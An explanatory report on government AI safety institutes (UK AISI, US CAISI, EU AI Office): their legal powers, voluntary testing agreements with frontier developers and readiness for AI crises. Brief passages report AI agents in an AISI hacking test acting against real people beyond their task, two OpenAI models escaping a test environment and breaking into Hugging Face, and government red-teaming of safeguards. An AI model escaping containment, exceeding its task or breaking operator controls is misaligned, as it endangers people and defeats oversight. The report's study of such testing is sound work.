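# Government AI safety institutes and frontier developers in preparing for AI crises

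## What is a government AI safety institute, and why would it matter in a crisis?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies the most advanced AI models. The first two were the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body later renamed CAISI. Both examine models with the consent of the companies that build them, often before public release. This early access could matter a great deal in a crisis, because few other officials will have worked with the model.

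The models at issue are frontier models, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, explain chemistry and carry out tasks on the web. The standard rises as the field advances, so a model that led two years ago no longer qualifies. Few companies, known as frontier developers, build such models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published safety policy for these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and the group building the most advanced models is smaller.

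Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a water company's network. The minister's staff could open an account and try, but the public version has safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. These include classifiers, which are filters that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The staff would learn very little from a refusal about what the model could do for somebody who got past the filters. They need a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it usually does. That requires a version with the safeguards off, which only the model's developer can supply.

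The company also runs the model on its own systems, so it holds the logs of what people ask the model to do, and it employs most of the people who know how the model works. The UK government called this a "large information asymmetry" and thought the pace of progress made it worse. Even the developers don't fully know at first what a new model can do. The government also warned that people often discover a model's abilities and limits only after millions have used it and other products depend on it.

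The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download and test these models without asking. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. So a government that tested only open-weight models would learn about new dangers several months after they appeared in closed ones.

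### How the institutes arose

In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces all the institutes back to that taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with around £100 million in funding, in November 2023, when the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

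In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated with the leading companies for a chance to test their newest models before release, chiefly for dangers to national security such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced at Bletchley that a US institute would run the tests. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked there from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, which relied on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford lent Reich to the government free of charge, which Reich considered one of the chief qualifications for the job.

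A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more have joined since. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

The British and American institutes and the international network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, though Australia's institute keeps it. Britain's AISI replaced it with "security". The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) introduced it to American industry under that name. It was renamed again after President Trump began a campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence". *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives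 the current name. The international network is now called "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Reich, an outside observer, considered the British change only branding in early 2025. Testing continued. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

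### What counts as a crisis

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly does so, or acts outside what its operators allowed. Normal procedures can easily handle most incidents. An AI crisis, or emergency, is an incident, or the threat of one, that is too severe or too fast for those procedures to handle.

A crisis may also begin before anyone knows whether AI is involved. On 13 November 2026, a reported telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a briefing that afternoon at which a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, whether AI might be the cause. Mullin could not rule anything out. Nobody had established the cause yet, and the account gives no evidence that AI was involved. But someone in government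 has to be able to answer that question within hours, which takes technical knowledge that most departments lack.

The most familiar kind of AI crisis is misuse, in which people use a model to carry out a large attack they could not have managed alone. Since its early days, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. If criminals did this to a real hospital network, the developer could see the accounts and the requests, while the security services might know who the attackers were and what they wanted.

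A model can also act outside its operators' control without any attacker involved. The clearest public example happened at a safety institute. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web access, took sustained action against real people, although the task had not called for it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for weeks afterwards.

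Another kind of crisis could start with a flaw in a model that many services already depend on, because withdrawing the model would break those services. In a small example from July 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a skilled attacker could in some circumstances have taken over the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other sites. CAISI's experts first judged the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further work they built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If criminals had found the flaws first, the result might have been a wave of hijacked accounts with no obvious common cause.

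### Information in both directions

People often describe the institutes as intermediaries between company and state. In practice this means that knowledge passes through them both ways.

A government AI safety institute can look for weaknesses in a model before its release if the company grants pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside tester to examine the unreleased model. The company does this under a voluntary agreement, which no law obliges it to sign or keep. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the government teams versions of its models ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards, along with details of how the safeguards worked and which faults it already knew about. The testers attacked the models, told the engineers which attacks succeeded, and attacked again after the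 engineers had made repairs. OpenAI went through the same cycle from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week, and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI.

The government also receives what the testers learn. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes: to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. The UK government uses AISI's published findings to inform policy decisions. AISI has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. A minister can best use a plain statement that a coming model can do something its predecessors could not. Defenders can use the same news to start fixing vulnerabilities before attackers get the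 model.

In return, the state contributes knowledge that the company lacks. A developer can find out how its model answers a question about a pathogen, but it is much less likely to know which step in making a weapon has held real groups back. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that detailed models of risk often require highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. State testers can build that information into their tests. Presumably much of it then never has to leave government, because the company can learn from a failed test without learning the secret behind it. Anthropic credits the government teams with expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

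Most of the public detail about this exchange comes from the two companies, which both published on 12 September 2025 and had an incentive to present it well. AISI's companion post is only a few paragraphs long and links to the companies' websites for the rest. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent are described specifically enough to be convincing, but it is far harder for outsiders to tell how much information reaches ministers and how fast.

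### Finding, reporting and directing

A government AI safety institute may test dangerous models without being in charge when one goes wrong. The work involves three separate jobs, and the institutes mainly do one of them.

That job is to find weaknesses, ideally before release. It doesn't include certifying that a system is safe. AISI's staff wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for their tests to do that, and Reich worried that the public would mistake the US institute for a certification agency anyway. Testing is also slow. In AISI's 2024 scheme, even the lightest round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including the time staff needed to check and write up the results, and the deepest could take several weeks more. Nobody can start that from nothing in the middle of an emergency, so the tests need to have been done beforehand. Even testing just before release may come late.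 *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

Whoever was running the system, usually the developer, has the first responsibility to report an incident. The UK government's 2023 document suggested that companies tell the authorities about incidents and near-misses, including what happened, when, which model was involved and whom it affected, but companies could ignore this advice. The US position has since become stricter. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An institute may receive such reports or help interpret them, and AISI had to write one itself after its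 own test went wrong.

Directing the response requires authority to decide whether to shut a model down, which banks or hospitals to warn, and what to tell the public. The institutes were not designed for this. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese bodies all began without regulatory powers, and AISI repeated in October 2026 that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. In the ChatGPT Agent case, CAISI reported the flaws it found to OpenAI, which chose to repair them at once. Had OpenAI refused, CAISI could have argued, but it could not have ordered a repair because the arrangement was voluntary.

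### Goodwill and independence

All of this depends on voluntary access that others can withdraw. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House reversed its position after 17 days, but until then AISI's early access to American models had depended on a foreign government's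 decision.

Companies have their own reasons to let the testers in. Reich thought the original bargain was easy to strike because it let companies say credibly that they were not grading their own homework, which might also protect them if a disaster led to lawsuits. But this only works if people believe the testers are independent, and testers who need to be invited back have some reason to be agreeable. Araujo and colleagues call the institutes' closeness to developers productive but also list it among the institutes' main problems, because it raises the fear of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. An institute that offends a developer may lose access to its next model. Yet if the institute tells a minister in an emergency that a model can safely stay online, the minister has to be able to trust that it would have said the opposite just as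 readily, even if that meant losing access.

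## How do countries design these bodies, and what can each one compel?

The White House was able to interrupt AISI's early access to American models in September 2026 partly because no British law guaranteed that access. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office both tests models and regulates the companies that make them. Since August 2026 it can demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers, and most of the smaller institutes are more like them than like the AI Office.

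### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it, so a minister can change its remit without a vote. The think tank CEPA points out that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, which means a department that receives a worrying finding can ignore it.

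AISI does have technical staff, and their number has roughly tripled since May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers. Araujo and colleagues recorded that its funding was to last until 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the companies pay. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The centre's staff helped when AISI had to rebuild the security of its own tests in 2026.

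CAISI is part of NIST, an agency that develops measurement methods and standards and does not regulate AI companies. According to NIST, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The limit to unclassified work matters because much of what the state knows about foreign weapons programmes or hacking groups is secret. For work involving secret information, CAISI coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. In 2024 its predecessor had about a dozen staff and $10 million.

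CAISI has two tasks that would be unusual for a body focused only on safety. It assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries, including whether they contain hidden backdoors, and it represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It also supports the evaluation of AI models during procurement, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. This gives companies that want federal customers a reason to do well in those evaluations, but CAISI cannot force them to take part.

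The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from the EU's AI Act. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can call for documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a company to take a model off the market.

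All of these powers apply as of December 2026. The Act's later deadlines, in December 2027 and August 2028, concern "high-risk" AI systems and do not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

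The office has started with the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its title suggests. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for models that could cause harm on a very large scale, had to answer additional questions about the duties that apply only to them.

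The stronger powers would be harder to use in an emergency, because someone would first have to work out what had gone wrong with the model. The evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also has no intelligence agency behind it, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. So the body with the most legal power has fewer evaluators than AISI and weaker ties to secret information than either AISI or CAISI.

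| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Directorate of the science and technology ministry | Centre within NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission |
| Legal basis | No statute | No authorisation from Congress as of early 2025 | AI Act |
| Staff and budget | Over 100 technical staff; £100 million until 2030 (2024 figure) | About a dozen staff; $10 million (2024 figures) | 36 people in the evaluation unit; €46.5 million in setup funding for the office |
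| Right to demand access | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Right to order changes | None | None | Yes, up to withdrawal of the model |
| Link to security agencies | National Cyber Security Centre | National Security Agency, defence and intelligence bodies | No intelligence agency of its own |

### The smaller institutes, and China

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Like the British and American bodies, it began without regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues describe its work on standards as light-touch, meaning it develops procedures that companies can choose to adopt.

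Singapore made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The centre had received $37 million in 2022. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had begun to work like the British institute or had mostly gained a new title.

That 2024 survey of seven jurisdictions did not include Australia or South Korea, but both now belong to the international network of institutes. In May 2026, Australia's institute signed an agreement with AISI to collaborate on good testing practice and share research findings. The agreement makes the Australian institute's staff better informed, but it gives neither institute any power over developers.

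China has no close equivalent to a government AI safety institute. A Chinese AI Safety Network links several research organisations, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and could not establish whether the projects on its website were its own. The Chinese state plans for AI emergencies through its national emergency system instead.

### What changed with the names

After the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, crime became more prominent in the institute's work, but AISI did not drop everything except hacking and weapons, judging by its dated list of publications. In July 2025 it described how it was tracking criminal uses of AI, in December it set out its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and in 2026 it published a method for measuring how far models help with fraud.

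The older work continued beside it, and it is hard to find a major line of research that ended when the institute changed its name. Two months after the change, AISI released a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers without human help. It later studied how chatbots persuade people and whether they flatter users. By February 2026 it had also chosen 60 projects for a £27 million programme on alignment, which is research into making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

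The American change of June 2025 went further, at least on paper. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government (NIST, 2025). The new body stayed inside NIST. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both national security standards and no limits on innovators. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

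Both readings have some support. The tasks listed in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* still cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the dangers that the first institute was set up to test for. They also cover the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems, and this work has become very visible. In 2026 CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it assessed a third, Kimi K3, with AISI.

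The latest American change looks like one of vocabulary only. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI's full name changed to match, but its published mission is still recognisably the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In November CAISI released draft guidance for public comment on measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. This is a standard question in safety testing, though NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft in the new vocabulary.

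The new term still creates a practical problem, because researchers and companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, whereas federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A week later, some federal agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In an emergency, a hospital or a foreign government could easily take an American warning about an "SI incident" to mean something much stranger than a faulty software agent.

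### Best practice in place of rules

On 12 October 2026 AISI published its view of what developers should do differently. It argued that several of the usual practices for managing risk had not kept up with AI's rapid progress. In September the prime minister had promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI's statement came within days of the White House's decision to let British testers see new American models again.

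The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Instead, it described the problems it expects and the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, and invited developers to work out the details with it. AISI based this advice on three years of testing models from several companies. Each developer knows its own models far better than AISI does, but rarely sees how its rivals' models fail.

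AISI hopes that the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards. Voluntary documents sometimes acquire legal weight. For example, companies may decline to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office then expects them to comply with its three chapters in some other way. A British code could gain similar weight if Parliament passed a law that referred to it, or if large customers wrote it into their contracts, but until then developers can ignore AISI's advice.

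CAISI took a similar approach in the same week. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which an AI agent still in training or testing takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's controls in the process. The practices cover preparation, detection, shutting the activity down, recovery and reporting.

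The NSA took part through its own Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026), so a tester with no enforcement powers can publish advice under an intelligence agency's name, which probably makes companies read it more carefully. The advice also fills a gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

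### The international network

The institutes also work together through a network they founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

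The new name describes the work accurately. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to compare testing tools and discuss the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. At the same time, they completed their first joint guidance on good testing practice. Shared methods would help in a crisis because an official in Tokyo could understand a result from London without first asking how the test worked. Several institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

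These arrangements do not amount to an emergency service, which would need duty officers on call at night, a common scale of severity, and advance permission from developers to pass confidential findings across borders. The network's published work is about measurement, and its membership would complicate anything more ambitious. The EU's member is a regulator, while CAISI's mission includes resisting foreign regulation of American companies. A developer might also hesitate to let the UK institute share a finding that could reach the EU regulator and lead to a fine.

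In an emergency, agreements between pairs of countries would probably matter more. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and model access. Their partnership survived two changes of name and was still active in July 2026, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3. But the White House's intervention two months later showed that even the closest of these partnerships can fail at short notice for political reasons.

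### Should the tester also be the regulator?

People who want to keep testing separate from regulation mostly argue that it makes companies more candid. Anthropic could tell AISI and CAISI about known faults in its safeguards at fairly low risk, because neither body could punish it. Under the AI Act, the same admission might become evidence in a case that ends in a fine, so the company's lawyers would want to review it first. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, and the formal requests began three weeks after the office gained its powers. It is too early to tell whether companies have become more guarded with the office as a result.

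A second argument is speed. Britain began testing models before their release within about ten months of announcing its taskforce. The EU started designing its rules in 2021 and could not enforce them against general-purpose models until August 2026. But most of that gap is the time it takes to pass a law and phase it in, and a regulator that already has its powers may act quickly.

The argument from expertise is weaker. AISI has more testers than the AI Office's evaluation unit, and some engineers may well prefer research to enforcement. But Britain recruited those testers deliberately, and a regulator with the same budget and freedom to hire could do the same.

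The argument against separating testing from enforcement is that findings may change nothing if the testing body can't compel companies to act on them. Voluntary testing works best with companies that already want to know about their faults, and worst with those that have something to hide or are in a hurry, because they can decline to take part or ignore the results. An emergency is perhaps more likely to begin at one of those companies.

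Legal powers don't guarantee that a regulator knows what AI models are doing, either. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The episode shows how little a regulator may know about a model's behaviour if nobody is obliged to tell it, or if it isn't already working closely with the company. It doesn't show that the AI Office's enforcement powers fail, because they were still days from taking effect.

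Participants in this dispute often conflate the power to inspect a model with the power to issue orders and fines. A government could give its testers a legal right to see a model and leave orders and fines to another body. Air accident investigators in many countries work roughly this way. They can compel evidence, but a separate regulator decides whether to ground the aircraft. The worry that companies will be less candid with testers is mainly a reason not to let testers punish them. It is a weaker objection to a right of access, although a company forced to hand over a model might still keep quiet about faults it already knew about.

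That arrangement also needs a regulator, and Britain has none for frontier models. If a developer refused to fix a dangerous flaw, AISI would have nobody to refer the case to.

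## What do the agreements with developers give each side?

AISI's and CAISI's access to a model depends on what its developer has agreed to show them. The British government has published the full text of one agreement, with Google DeepMind. CAISI has announced agreements with five companies but has not disclosed the terms, so outsiders have to infer them from press releases, company blog posts and a set of government slides.

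The first American agreements date from August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these written statements of what the parties intended to do were not legally binding. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, identified the renegotiated partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

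NIST has not explained which terms changed, but its description of the agreements' purpose did. In 2024 the aim was to study capabilities and safety risks and find ways to reduce those risks. In 2026 NIST still mentioned improvements to the companies' products, but it also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that agreed to safety research in 2024 may now, under a different president, also be supplying evidence about the race with China.

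### What the company hands over

The 2024 agreements covered major new models before and after their release. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March also list a waiver of the companies' terms of service. Those terms normally forbid customers to jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, which safety testers may need to do repeatedly. For AISI, OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

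Access after release matters because early access doesn't guarantee that an institute will find a model's flaws early. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but used it mainly to learn how the system was built. It found the product's two security flaws by attacking the released version.

NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but doesn't say how often. The companies' own accounts are more specific. Anthropic let the government testers see its classifiers' scores for each attempted attack, so the testers could refine attacks that had failed. It also gave them its detailed content rules, including specific requests that its models should refuse. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor its products for misuse, and turned off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately.

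Real attackers have none of this help. OpenAI makes this point in its own defence, but it's fair, and it affects how a minister should interpret a finding. If AISI breaks a safeguard using the designer's notes, the safeguard has a weakness, but a criminal group won't necessarily find it soon.

The British text is vaguer about access. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published by DSIT, the department that houses AISI, the company promises "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum doesn't define "priority", specify how long before release access begins, or mention versions without safeguards. The company also promises to exchange information on emerging security risks, economic effects and signs that AI progress is accelerating. This information could prove as useful as the testing, since a developer would probably notice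 faster progress in its own laboratories well before an outside tester could.

### Who sees the results, and what the public learns

In the United States, a finding can reach agencies well beyond CAISI. In November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The founding members were the defence department, including the NSA; the energy department and ten of its national laboratories; the homeland security department, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

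Specialists from these agencies may take part in the evaluations and regularly comment on them through the taskforce. This helps because a weapons chemist at a national laboratory can judge a model's answer about nerve agents far better than a software engineer at NIST can. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can ask a model questions that would reveal a secret if outsiders saw them.

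According to the NIST slides, the taskforce also aims to pass findings to other parts of the national security community "for use in their mission space", but NIST doesn't list those uses. The NSA both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it could have two different reasons to care that a new model is good at hacking. There may also be a less formal channel. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently received a request to report informally to an office of the White House.

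The public learns much less. Under the American memoranda, CAISI shares its results with the company confidentially, to improve safeguards and testing methods. NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations but doesn't list the models, so outsiders can't tell how many each company accepted or how many led to a fix. The AI Action Plan does call for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate.

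Confidentiality is justified while a flaw is still open, because publishing it would help attackers. The case for silence is weaker once the company has repaired the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic described some repaired flaws in 2025, but they chose which ones. The White House also withheld details of the voluntary testing framework it finalised on 3 August 2026. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

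The British memorandum has no clause on publishing test results, so it gives neither AISI a right to publish nor Google DeepMind a veto. A separate research memorandum provides for joint reports and publications, according to the company's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). But a joint research paper is not the same as a test result that only one party wants to release.

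### How either side can leave

The DSIT memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it has no clause on leaving early, so in practice either side can stop at any time. Even a month's notice would give AISI time to finish a test already under way, but the memorandum doesn't require any.

A company that leaves an agreement, or never joins one, faces political pressure. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was urging Meta, which had not signed, to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. A company can lawfully refuse such a request, but it may not feel free to do so if it also wants government contracts or a say in future AI laws.

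The pressure can also work against the testers. During the White House's intervention of September 2026, the British government had no contract to invoke.

### What the British agreements cover besides testing

Most of the Google DeepMind memorandum covers public services and science rather than safety. Under the first of its three sections, on public services, Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments and will seek to develop a version of Gemini, its family of AI models, grounded in England's national curriculum. The second section gives British scientists priority access to several of the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. AISI appears only in the third section, which also covers using AI to find and fix threats to the country's computer networks.

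The department that employs the testers is also discussing products with the company whose models they test. Under the memorandum, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in competitions for government work, and neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in later purchases. These terms protect rival bidders, at least on paper, but they do less to protect the testers, who may still find it awkward to report problems with a model that their own minister hopes to see in schools.

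Under the separate research memorandum, AISI and Google DeepMind will study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models can harm people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly, and how AI might affect the economy. To study the economic effects, they plan to simulate real work tasks and have experts score them.

Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with AISI also goes beyond testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, plus a study of how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The company will also develop shared datasets and procedures with CAISI for adversarial tests, which deliberately try to make a system fail. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* briefly lists the same topics for the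 British agreement and links to Microsoft's post, but gives no terms of access. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft and OpenAI also support a British government project on alignment.

### What each side gains

The state mainly gains early warning. Officials also learn how to test, which they could not do nearly as well from outside. In the ChatGPT Agent case, CAISI's team used the agent to help look for its own flaws, and so gained practice with the kind of tool that attackers would use.

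Working relationships may matter as much as any single finding. Anthropic and the institutes kept daily communication channels open during critical phases of their work. An official who needs an answer quickly is better off if they already know which engineer to ask and have debated a test result with that engineer before.

The company gets specialist testing that it could hardly buy elsewhere. Microsoft regularly tests its own systems, but considers the expertise needed for national security testing unique to bodies such as CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with. The Google DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments, so the company does not pay for AISI's work. Testing can also lead to considerable changes in a product. After government testers found an attack that reliably got past Anthropic's safeguards, the company rebuilt the safeguards' basic design instead of fixing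 only that vulnerability.

The company also gains the political cover that Reich described. OpenAI, for example, was able to report AISI's view that the company's safeguards against biological misuse had become substantially stronger. OpenAI has since argued for a single national regime in which the federal government, with a stronger CAISI, leads the testing of the most advanced models. The argument has merit, because few American states could assemble the same expertise. It also suits OpenAI, which would find one federal tester easier to deal with than different rules in each state.

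### Do voluntary promises hold?

In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading companies were still not giving the British institute access to their models before release, less than six months after they had backed such testing at Bletchley.

That complaint no longer applies to the companies that have worked most closely with the institutes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute four months later, and they took part in the joint testing of 2025 though no law required them to.

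Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split eight commitments that the Biden White House had secured from AI companies, starting in 2023, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then scored 16 companies using only what each had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

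The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Two of the 16 companies (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with government, because their memoranda gave the American institute direct access to their models. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the institute. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government anything that wasn't already public.

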